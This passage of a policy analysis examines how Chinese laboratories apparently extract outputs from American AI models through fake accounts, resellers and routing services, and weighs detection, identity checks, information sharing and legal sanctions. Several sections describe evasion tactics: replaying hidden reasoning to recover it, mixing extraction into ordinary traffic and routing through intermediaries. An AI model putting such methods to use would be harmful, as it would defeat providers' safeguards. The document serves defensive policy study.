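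Whether such a cut hurts a rival depends on how much it needed the lost data. The Frontier Model Forum lists the number of outputs collected among the factors that determine a student's abilities. But when Liu and colleagues raised the number of prompts from 100 to 10,000, plain imitation produced students of about the same accuracy throughout, and two other methods produced worse ones. Their students were small and already well trained, so the finding may not apply to a company building a frontier model. It does suggest that cutting the number of tokens by 99% could reduce the benefit by much less than 99%.

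### Who pays for the filters

Anthropic describes the system as "roughly as robust" as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build bioweapons, and says that its classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use. Even an error rate this low can affect many people on a large service. If honest customers sent 100 million requests a day, a filter that wrongly blocked 0.1% of them would block 100,000. If extractors sent 3 million requests a day, nearly all the blocked requests would be theirs. But if they sent only 10,000, at least ten of every eleven blocked requests would come from honest customers.

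Some of those customers would also have to pay, because since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain requests that its filters block before the model answers. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic applies it only where it believes the filter's error rate is below 0.1%, but a customer whom the filter misjudges still pays without getting an answer. Clubic adds that several developers had to modify their software to work with the new restrictions on conversations and reasoning traces.

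Anthropic says it also gave up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. This makes its commitment more credible, since a company that only wanted good publicity could have gotten it for less money. The lost revenue is also a reason that a provider with less money, or less fear of Chinese competition, might not do the same.

### The less protected models

Filters on a new model do little to protect older ones. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic's two-stage classifier covers Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. The company plans to add it to any future model strong enough to attract distillers, but its less advanced models don't necessarily have it. A rival that can't get what it wants from the strongest model can turn to the best poorly protected model from any developer, so protecting the newest model denies the rival only the difference in capability between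 the two.

Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, is the most relevant case because the NSA, CISA and FBI say it drew on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic sends some Fable users to this older model, and the new classifier doesn't cover it. This doesn't prove that Fable's defences drove Zhipu away, because Opus 4.8 was available before Fable and Zhipu may have started with it.

But if Zhipu relied on an older teacher model, that did not hold it back much. Anthropic says that Zhipu took hacking abilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that a US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3, so a better filter on Claude can't remove the abilities it already has.

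Other companies have strongly preferred the newest model when they could get it. Anthropic reported in February that MiniMax redirected its campaign to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The American agencies say that Moonshot used Fable 5 itself to develop Kimi K3. Companies wouldn't go to this trouble if older models worked just as well, so protecting the strongest model does deny them something useful.

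Lambert writes that a laboratory without its own training process for a skill can gain enormously from a leading model's answers in that area, whereas many models can do the routine work of cleaning data. Restricting Fable would therefore hurt a rival that wants its most advanced skills much more than one that wants to sort a large amount of text.

Older models can also weaken the protection of newer ones more directly. Researchers showed in 2026 that less capable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could expose the hidden reasoning of stronger models from the same company, and OpenAI closed a remaining gap only in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Anthropic's rule against older models reading newer traces addresses this weakness, but it doesn't stop a rival from learning from what the older model can do on its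 own. To prevent that, Anthropic would have to extend its filters to every model still worth copying, or retire the models it doesn't want to protect, including ones that customers have built their products on.

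## Identifying who is behind the queries

A provider can block a request for hidden reasoning without knowing who sent it. But much of what a rival collects is ordinary answers, which the provider can refuse only by deciding that a particular customer shouldn't have them. To do that, it has to link requests to one another, and ideally to the laboratory that wanted the answers.

### Four kinds of signal

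CNAS sorts the evidence into four kinds of signal. Prompt signals come from the text of the request and the model's reply, such as a demand for detailed reasoning on thousands of unrelated problems. Identity signals come from the account, including its email address, payment card and age. Network signals show where a request came from, including its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Behavioural signals are patterns over time, such as many accounts using the same template.

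The content of queries and network signals can both mislead. The Frontier Model Forum describes extractors who ask a model to grade a piece of work and explain its criteria, but teachers do that too. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, reports that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April. Qian implies that Chinese users reaching Claude from abroad are part of the reason, but Anthropic can't treat everyone in Singapore as a suspect.

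Several weak signals together can be convincing. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, looks for accounts that send thousands of requests where a normal customer sends a few dozen, and for many new accounts appearing at once, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a Romanian article based on CNBC's reporting. Simultaneous changes in behavior can also link accounts. Anthropic says that Zhipu's 273 fraudulent accounts first targeted Claude Fable's hacking abilities, then switched to Opus 4.6 when Anthropic strengthened Fable's protections, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). Hundreds of unrelated customers would be unlikely to make that switch together.

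### One request, several companies

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese laboratory wants Claude to grade a solution to a programming problem. If she sends the request through Anthropic's own API under her own name, Anthropic can see all four kinds of signal.

Now suppose she goes through a transfer station, an intermediary that resells access to blocked models and hides who is asking. Anthropic still receives her prompt, because Claude can't answer without it. But the account is in someone else's name, the IP address belongs to a server abroad, and the account's history mixes her request with other customers' translation and debugging requests.

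She could also use a routing service such as OpenRouter, which CNAS calls a "commercial token mixer". These services give programmers a single connection to many companies' models and send each request to whichever offers the best price or performance. Suppose the service sends her request to Claude on Bedrock, a platform run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS can read the prompt, but its customer is the routing service. The routing service knows which of its customers sent the request, but has no obligation to tell anyone. Anthropic may see nothing, because AWS guarantees that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". If her next request goes to GPT on Microsoft's cloud, neither cloud company sees both requests.

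The table summarises what each company can see, based on CNAS's account.

| Company | Prompt | Identity and network | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, on its own API | Full text | Whoever connects, who may be an intermediary | Activity on its own service |
| Cloud provider, on its own platform | Full text | Whoever connects, who may be an intermediary | Activity on its own platform |
| Developer, when a cloud provider hosts its model | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
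| Routing service | Text passes through it | Its own customer | That customer's requests to every host |
| Transfer station that forwards requests | Full text, in principle | The buyer, in principle | The buyer's requests |
| Reseller of account credentials only | Little | The buyer, at most | Little |

The companies with the most useful records often have the least reason to examine them. A developer loses if a competitor catches up, but a cloud provider can sell whichever model is popular. AWS, Google and Microsoft also host models from companies that Anthropic accuses of extraction. Routing services earn more when they process more requests. OpenRouter offers a setting that restricts requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but customers have to turn it on.

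A determined collector can also replace the routing company with free software run on their own machines, so no outside business holds a record connecting the requests. CNAS sees no way to regulate that software, because anyone can set up another copy.

### The resale market

CNAS scanned the internet for software that transfer stations commonly use and found it disproportionately in Hong Kong and Singapore, which it considers major hubs. Sellers advertise openly on Chinese shopping platforms, where the leading Claude reseller has completed more than 50,000 transactions. CloseAI calls itself Asia's largest business platform of this kind. It claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses.

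A hypothetical example shows why a station can treat bans this way. If a replacement account costs $10 and each account carries $1,000 worth of traffic before the provider closes it, bans add 1% to the station's costs. If the provider closes accounts ten times sooner, bans add 10%. The speed of bans therefore matters as much as their number.

Qian thinks the White House and Anthropic misread this market when they describe proxy networks as tools that a few laboratories designed for extraction. Most of the customers she describes are professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who want a better model at a lower price. Separate businesses supply the accounts, run the stations and resell to individuals. When a provider shuts down one operator, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can open within hours.

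Stations often sell access for about a tenth of the official price. Qian explains that they exploit discounts and share subscriptions among customers, and some use accounts bought with stolen cards. They can also secretly substitute a cheaper model. She cites an audit of 17 of these services by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center. On a medical test, the services' supposed Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, while the model scored almost 84% through Google's official API.

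Finally, stations can keep a copy of every conversation. Several Chinese developers said that the real profit came from these logs, though Qian couldn't verify in May that operators were systematically selling them. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime of buying such transcripts from data suppliers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route much harder to stop than direct extraction. The people who had the conversations may only have wanted help with their code, and the laboratory that trains on the logs never needs an account. The laboratory does take a risk, since a transcript labelled "Claude" may have come from a cheaper model.

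### False alarms and small campaigns

Even a provider that sees every prompt has trouble finding a small campaign. Suppose it receives $N$ requests a day, of which $E$ are extraction. Its detector catches a share $q$ of the extraction and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the honest requests. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{qE}{qE + f(N-E)}$$

A hypothetical provider receives a billion requests a day and uses a detector that catches 90% of extraction, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% for its own classifier.

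| Extraction requests a day | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 2,700,000 | 997,000 | 73% |
| 300,000 | 270,000 | 999,700 | 21% |
| 30,000 | 27,000 | 999,970 | 2.6% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. The first row resembles Alibaba's campaign at its peak, by Anthropic's count. In the last row, a provider that banned accounts after one flag would act against about 37 honest requests for every extraction request. This method is therefore unlikely to catch collectors who gather answers slowly, yet even at 30,000 answers a day, a collector would have as many examples as R1's fine-tuning set within a month.

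Judging accounts over time works much better. Suppose the provider examines 100 requests from each account and acts only if at least five are flagged. Honest accounts would average 0.1 flags each, and fewer than one in 10 million would reach five by chance. Accounts used only for extraction would average 90.

A collector can respond by mixing extraction with other traffic. If one request in a hundred is extraction, the account averages about one flag per hundred requests, and the five-flag rule catches fewer than one such account in 200. The provider can do better by examining 1,000 requests. The mixed account then averages ten flags and an honest one averages one, so a threshold of eight catches about 78% of mixed accounts and wrongly catches about one honest account in 100,000. But waiting for more requests gives the collector time to take more answers, and a transfer station can supply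 the other 99 requests in each hundred at no cost because its ordinary customers pay for them.

These calculations assume that false alarms are random, which they won't be. A mathematician who always asks for detailed proofs might set off the detector every day. Repeated flags are a good reason for a person to look at an account, but they aren't proof of extraction.

Real campaigns have spread their requests in very different ways. The Alibaba campaign used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), which works out at up to about 860 requests per account a day. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began in early July. At its height, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 extraction requests over two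 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. That is about four requests per user, too few for a volume limit to catch.

OpenAI found more of the operation by comparing users' prompts. Its investigators connected a cluster of more than 15,000 users, The Tribune reports, and the company says it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI now closes whole networks of accounts at once, sometimes tens of thousands in a week. The article compares this to collective punishment, since one exposed account can get every connected account closed. If some of those accounts came from a transfer station, ordinary buyers would lose access along with the extractors.

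Comparing prompts may not help when the prompts come from real people. Moonshot spread the customer questions it forwarded to Claude over 5,380 accounts, by Anthropic's count, an average of five or six requests per account a day. The customers weren't trying to extract anything, so their prompts alone reveal little, even though Anthropic could read every one.

Anthropic still found the operation. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot saved records of Claude's hidden reasoning and replayed them in new sessions to recover the full text, which ordinary users don't do. A more careful operator could forward its customers' questions and keep only the visible answers, leaving much less evidence to find.

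### Checking the customer's identity

If accounts were harder to obtain, collectors couldn't replace them as easily. Anthropic already asks for a phone number, a foreign payment card and a matching billing address. In September 2025, it also barred companies anywhere that are more than half owned by businesses based in unsupported countries such as China. Since April 2026, it has required some users to show government photo ID and take a live selfie. Qian calls this the strictest check on any major consumer AI service.

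Qian doubts that the identity check will stop the stations. Software can forge documents and faces, and when that fails, agents can pay people in poorer countries to complete the check themselves. A similar market already existed for Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises, where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. Qian's evidence about recruitment for AI accounts comes from informal conversations and desk research, so the scale of that recruitment is unknown. She could still use Claude from mainland China without triggering the check.

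The Worldcoin price gives a rough idea of what verification would cost a large company. At $30 each, 3,500 verified identities would cost $105,000, and verifying the roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February would cost about $720,000. An extra $30 might deter a student, but Alibaba could easily afford either amount. Verification would hinder a company more if the provider also limited how much a new customer could buy, because the company would then need many more identities. The same limit would inconvenience a start-up that suddenly needed more capacity.

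Checking documents also can't establish who will use the answers. An engineer in Nairobi could pass the check with genuine documents and then sell the account. CNAS wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to help write guidance on verifying business customers. Verifying businesses may be more useful because a company has owners and a trading history to check. But verifying a routing service wouldn't identify its customers unless the service checked them too.

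User checks place a heavy burden on people in blocked countries who are not involved in extraction. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. They break Anthropic's rules by using it, but most are presumably not training a competitor. Stricter checks push them towards intermediaries that can read and sell their work. A House of Representatives committee found that some of this traffic also passes through China Telecom and China Unicom, which must cooperate with Chinese security services, according to CNAS.

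People recruited to pass the checks also risk identity theft, since a criminal who has images of someone's face and documents can reuse them to open a bank account in that person's name. Qian argues that AI companies' restrictions increase demand for a trade in identities whose victims may never have used Claude.

Blocking a country also makes extractors harder to detect, because ordinary programmers there use the same transfer stations. If ordinary Chinese programmers could buy access directly, a larger share of the traffic left on those stations would be suspicious. This isn't a sufficient reason to lift the restrictions, which have other purposes.

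### Sharing signals between companies

Companies could recover some of the missing information by sharing what they know. Urwin (2026) reports in *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about extraction in April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. IAPS describes the exchange of technical indicators among leading companies as ad hoc. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead a permanent framework, mainly to help smaller developers, cloud platforms and routing services that lack their own experts.

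CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from text. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can directly convert the code back into the text. If OpenAI and Google submitted matching hashes, they would know that they had both received the same prompt, without showing each other any customer's words. Technology companies already use a similar system to find copies of terrorist videos and images.

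The method would work best against campaigns that reuse the same text. For example, companies that hashed Alibaba's fixed instruction separately could have recognised it wherever it appeared. But changing one word produces a completely different code with ordinary hashes. Software that matches similar texts would tolerate small changes, but would also produce more false matches. Neither approach would reliably find questions from Moonshot's real customers.

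American antitrust law makes companies cautious about sharing more than this, because authorities worry when competitors exchange information about customers or agree on whom to refuse. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information shouldn't raise such concerns, and Congress added an exemption the following year. But the agencies and Congress had malware and network intrusions in mind, so it's unclear whether the guidance or the exemption covers sharing information about a collector who pays for answers under a false name.

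The Stored Communications Act also complicates sharing information between companies, because it restricts when providers may disclose customers' messages and records. One exception lets a provider disclose information to protect its own rights or property, but it is less clear that OpenAI may use it to warn Google about a customer who might target Gemini next. In June, CNAS asked for joint guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC confirming that companies may share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. The agencies do not appear to have issued it.

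Guidance wouldn't release AWS from its promise to customers either. Many businesses use a cloud platform because they don't want an AI developer to see their data. It might be better if the developer supplied its detection software and the cloud company ran it, passing on only a warning about an account. The prompts would stay on the cloud platform, as the customer expects, but the contract might still need to permit the warning.

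The forum's membership is also incomplete. CNAS noted in June that xAI didn't belong, so members might learn nothing about a campaign against Grok until it reached their own models. CNAS also wants routing services to take part in the work on distillation. These services would have a reason to cooperate, because their business depends on access to American models.

The companies report more cooperation since then. OpenAI gave its findings on the July campaign to the forum and to government information-sharing channels. It also worked with outside providers to close accounts whose activity had moved through their services. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. But OpenAI acknowledged in September that it still had to make sure partner-hosted versions of its models had the same protections as its own products.

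### What intelligence agencies can add

A company can often tell that several thousand accounts belong together without learning who controls them. In the July case, OpenAI attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot but couldn't tell whether all the operators it saw were working together. An intelligence agency may know who owns a server or which company is paying a reseller.

CNAS wants the NSA to pass such information to developers and cloud companies through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already works with defence contractors and mostly uses unclassified material. Few AI companies have staff with security clearances or rooms where they can handle classified material, so CNAS also suggests that the government sponsor clearances for a few investigators. Because the agencies would be helping some companies against their competitors, intelligence work has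 to stay separate from commercial activity, and CNAS says existing oversight rules should ensure this.

The September advisory from the NSA, FBI and CISA made public some of what the government knows. It covers access through APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators and shared premium subscriptions, according to *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026). The advisory names six companies, which helps a provider decide whom to investigate but doesn't connect any particular account to DeepSeek. To make that connection possible, the agencies would have to share details they may not want to publish, because a transfer station could read them too and change its servers the same day.

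Private warnings could avoid that problem, but they would be harder to challenge. Outsiders could spot the public advisory's mistake about R1, but a customer who loses an account because of a private warning can't check the evidence. A provider can reduce the risk of closing an account wrongly by examining the account's own record before acting on the warning.

Klein admits that stopping these campaigns completely is very hard, but thinks slowing them is worth the effort. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) doubts that technical measures alone can change the incentives, even if they greatly raise the cost or make the resulting models much worse.

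## What the law can reach

A company that loses thousands of accounts to a provider's filters loses little more than the cost of replacing them. Only the law could hurt it more. Calling an extraction campaign "theft" conflates two separate acts. The first is gaining access to a model under a false name, through someone else's account, or after a ban. The second is training a student model on the answers.

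Gaining access to a model by deception and training on its answers can each happen without the other. A transfer station that sells Claude to hobbyists deceives the provider but trains nothing. A laboratory can also train on answers that honest customers have posted online without lying to anyone. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal analysis first published by Lawfare, concludes that American law is most useful against the deception, and that lawmakers should be wary of extending it to the training.

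### Terms of service

The clearest rules against using a deployed model to train a rival are contractual. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training a competing system without permission.

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. When a laboratory buys access through a transfer station, the person who accepted Anthropic's terms may be a stranger who sold an account for a few dollars. Anthropic can sue that person, who probably has no money and may not have known what the account was for. Anthropic accuses SenseTime of buying other people's transcripts, which doesn't require an account.

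Even if the provider sued the right defendant, it would have to show what it lost. If the extractor paid for the answers, the provider didn't lose that revenue. The larger loss is the business that went to a rival's improved model. To calculate that loss, a court would need to know how much the answers improved the model, which nobody outside the companies can measure.

The closest case to a test that Sokhansanj describes is a recent lawsuit over jailbreaking, which included a trade-secret claim. Observers thought the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits. A provider that wants a ruling on its ban on training could sue an American company rather than a Chinese one. Elon Musk has testified that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models, and an American court could easily exercise jurisdiction over xAI.

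### Who owns an answer

Copyright is the weakest legal basis for stopping distillation. It could protect a developer's code, but customers never receive the code, so distillation can't copy it. Copyright doesn't protect the model's answers unless a human contributed enough to count as their author, because an AI system can't be an author. Sokhansanj doesn't want lawmakers to change this, since a company would then control what people do with text it didn't write. He also rules out patents, because distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method and the leading developers haven't claimed that it does.

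Trade-secret law looks more promising, because developers keep their models secret. But it protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and providers give ordinary answers to anyone with an account. A developer's best argument is that a million answers can together reveal something that one answer doesn't. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a company offered life insurance quotes online, and a competitor allegedly scraped enough of them to reconstruct a competitively threatening portion of the underlying database. A federal appeals court let the trade-secret claim proceed, even though anyone could have looked up a single quote.

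Sokhansanj thinks the argument extends no further than this case and doesn't cover distillation. The quotes came from a proprietary database, and the claim also involved copied software. A language model, by contrast, isn't a stored list of answers that a customer can copy out bit by bit.

He makes an exception for material that providers withhold from customers, such as full reasoning traces and word-by-word probabilities. In July, he wrote that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained it. That is no longer true if Anthropic is right that Moonshot recovered Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic works hard to keep that text hidden, so a legal claim over the recovered traces looks much stronger than one over ordinary answers, though winning it would protect only the traces.

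IAPS suggests a bolder theory, that a model's capabilities taken together could count as a trade secret, though it admits that this would be a "novel interpretation". If so, distillation could lead to sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The act requires the president to identify foreign people and companies that knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft is likely to seriously threaten national security or economic stability. He must impose at least five of twelve sanctions on each company. The act also covers anyone who gave the thieves significant support, which could include transfer stations. The government first imposed sanctions under the act on 24 February 2026, but that set no precedent for treating distillation as trade-secret theft.

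Sokhansanj worries that such a definition would spread beyond sanctions law. If officials treated Moonshot's training data as stolen secrets, American companies could use the same reasoning to sue each other and small developers of open models. Courts and agencies would then have created a new property right in model behaviour as a side effect of a dispute with China.

### Lying to get in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Breaking a provider's terms is generally not enough to violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted it as covering people who enter a part of a system that is closed to them, but not people who view permitted material for a bad reason.

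The law becomes more useful once a provider has blocked an extractor's access. Providers often cut off accounts that seem to be distilling their models, and an extractor who returns with a false account or a disguised location is getting around that block. Sokhansanj compares this to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

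How a laboratory obtained its data therefore matters more than how it used the data. The table applies these arguments to four routes.

| How the laboratory gets the answers | Claim under the terms of service | Claim under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| It uses an account in its own name | Good, if it trains a competing model | Weak, because it had permission to use the model |
| It returns under a false name after a ban | Good against whoever opened the account | Plausible, because it got around a block |
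| It uses stolen credentials | Doubtful, because it may have agreed to nothing | Strongest, because this is closest to *Cuomo* |
| It buys transcripts from a reseller | Doubtful, because it may have agreed to nothing | Weak, because it never used the provider's computers |

The last route may give a laboratory the same training data as the third, so a successful crackdown on false accounts could make transcripts more attractive. The theory also covers people nobody is trying to catch. If disguising one's location is enough to break the law, an academic in Shanghai who uses Claude to debug code may have broken the same law as Alibaba's operators.

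Prosecutors might also charge wire fraud, which is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications. They wouldn't have to show that anyone crossed a technical barrier. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials may qualify. The case would be easy to make against an extractor who used a stolen payment card, but harder against one who gave a false name and paid the full price, because the prosecutor would have to explain what property the provider lost. CNAS adds that selling fraudulent credentials may itself be a crime in many countries, and that payments connected with these offences could count as money laundering, so resellers and the people who move their money could also face charges.

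A conviction would punish the deception but would not undo the training. If the student is an open-weight model, thousands of people may have downloaded it before the trial begins. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* points out that criminal charges against people in China would be hard to enforce under any statute.

### Suing a reseller abroad

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows some of what a private company can do. The group ran a transfer station, "oai reverse proxy", that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its customers used the models to make fake sexual images of people without their consent. Microsoft sued in December 2024, and the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

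The suit identified people who had been hiding behind a proxy, which an account ban does not do. A civil case can also be useful even if no defendant appears, because an American court can give orders to American businesses such as Cloudflare, the network company through which the Storm-2139 service routed its stolen credentials. But collecting damages in Iran would be harder, and CNAS cites the case as an example of how limited enforcement is. Operators can also dissolve one company and start again under another name.

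Extraction would also be harder to prosecute or sue over than Storm-2139's conduct was. That group used stolen credentials, and no government defends what the group's customers did with them. Moonshot can say that it was training a model, which Beijing calls normal practice.

CNAS wants American officials to seek help from governments in the places where transfer stations are concentrated. The Justice Department would ask local authorities for legal assistance against particular operators, diplomats would press governments to enforce their own laws on fraud and computer access, and the Treasury would warn banks about the trade. The plan depends on host governments cooperating. Singapore might well do so, but Hong Kong has less reason to.

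### The memorandum and the bill

Michael Kratsios issued the White House's memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", but also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models. A memorandum can direct officials, but it can't create a new offence. The White House considers existing hacking and trade-secret laws inadequate for extraction on this scale, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026).

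The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, is the main attempt to add to them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April, the day before Kratsios's memorandum. As CNAS describes the bill, it would work like this:

1. The State Department regularly assesses extraction campaigns and identifies those responsible.
2. It publishes their names.
3. The committee of agencies that decides on additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, formally determines whether each of them belongs on it.
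4. The government may also freeze their assets and forbid Americans to deal with them.

The bill lists the kinds of unauthorised access that count as a "model extraction attack". It applies to "entities of concern" with links to particular countries, so it wouldn't cover an American company that did the same thing.

H.R. 8283 doesn't appear to have become law. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Lawmakers have been trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, but H.R. 8283 isn't among the four bills that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) names as sources for the language. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both houses.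 The unanimous committee vote suggests that it could attract support from both parties.

A milder proposal came in October, in a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter foreign extraction (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Because the bill aims to improve defences, it avoids most of the legal problems with punishing anyone.

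### Why a blacklisted company can still get answers

The government can put a company on the Entity List under existing law, but it needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company's activities threaten national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security describes this as a fairly low threshold and argues that the evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets it. Once a company is listed, suppliers need a licence to send it anything that American export rules cover, and officials would normally refuse to grant one.

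An answer from Claude isn't one of those things. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which manages the list, doesn't currently count cloud computing or API responses as controlled items. An American company would break the law if it shipped a listed laboratory a rack of advanced chips without a licence, but might not if it used the same chips in Virginia to answer the laboratory's questions. According to CNAS, a listing would require American hosts to screen for the listed company and would damage that company's reputation, but might not forbid the hosts from processing its requests.

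Zhipu's history shows the limits of putting a company on the Entity List. BIS added it in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Anthropic accuses it of running an extraction campaign in June and July 2026. A legal ban on answering Zhipu's queries wouldn't necessarily have changed this, because Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies and Zhipu used fraudulent accounts.

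Such a ban could have more effect on cloud platforms and routing services, which have weaker commercial reasons to look for extractors. CNAS proposes imposing one under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. An order could forbid Americans to supply computing or model access to named companies without blocking those companies' other business. Hosts would then have a legal reason to examine customers more closely, and honest customers would face more checks.

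CNAS also wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled hardware, including through cloud services and APIs, somewhat as it regulates exports. A more limited rule that BIS issued in November requires licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

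CNAS isn't entirely consistent about how much of this is necessary. It says an emergency order would provide immediate and independent authority to stop Americans from answering designated companies, but later says that without the Remote Access Security Act, neither an order nor a listing could fully prevent it. The best explanation may be that an emergency order binds Americans and people on American territory, while the Act would also apply to American-controlled hardware elsewhere. If so, the order should be enough for Claude on Anthropic's own service, and the Act would mainly help with hosts abroad.

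The government has already tried to apply export controls to models themselves, in a June 2026 order affecting two of Anthropic's. It withdrew the order by the end of the month, after lawmakers questioned its legal basis and a technology company sued (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### A ladder of sanctions

Just Security and CNAS both want the government to increase the pressure in stages, but they would start with different targets. Their proposals aren't independent, since CNAS credits a framework from the Law Reform Institute, and Just Security's contributor co-wrote that institute's analysis of the same legal powers.

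| Stage | Just Security | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| First | Put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List | Put foreign transfer stations and careless routing services on the Entity List |
| Second | Bar American cloud companies from supplying the laboratories with computing for training; freeze the assets of staff and proxy operators involved | Freeze the assets of intermediaries; bar American companies from supplying the laboratories with computing or model access |
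| Third | Freeze the laboratories' assets and threaten foreign companies that help them | Freeze the laboratories' assets |

At the third stage, the restrictions would automatically extend to any company at least half owned by a sanctioned laboratory, to stop the laboratory from continuing through a subsidiary. Just Security cites research showing that listed Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted companies within weeks. BIS had a similar ownership rule for the Entity List, but Washington suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

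The stages are meant to change a company's behaviour, so each one has to leave a harsher measure in reserve. Just Security proposes telling the laboratories how they can reduce the pressure, for example by making verifiable commitments to end their campaigns and dismantle the false accounts. Verification would be difficult because an American inspector can't easily establish that a laboratory in China has stopped buying transcripts.

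In the first stage, a listed company would also lose access to Nvidia's H200 chip, which Washington decided to let approved Chinese customers buy. The laboratories may not miss it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Full blocking sanctions would be a more serious threat to a company like Alibaba, which does a lot of business abroad.

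### What could go wrong

China could retaliate where the United States is vulnerable. Just Security expects retaliation to do little direct harm to American AI companies, which sell almost nothing in China, but says restrictions on critical minerals could do a great deal of harm. The United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Beijing has also previously banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Its suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could also withhold its models from the Western researchers who rely on them. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* cites a July report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to technology from its leading laboratories.

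Sanctions could also be imposed on the wrong company, or on the right one with poor evidence. "Reasonable cause" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require, and most of the evidence comes from the accused company's competitors. 何 reports concerns that the public list in H.R. 8283 would rely too heavily on what AI companies disclose, and describes a proposal for the government to publish a summary of the evidence for every accusation. Such summaries would help innocent companies defend themselves, but might also reveal investigators' methods to guilty ones.

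A company with good lawyers can challenge a blacklisting in court. Alibaba contested its place on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military, and in late October a federal judge ruled in its favour and blocked some of the restrictions, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. That list has its own legal standard, so the ruling doesn't show that an Entity List designation would fail in court, but it gives officials a reason to build a careful record before they name anyone for distillation.

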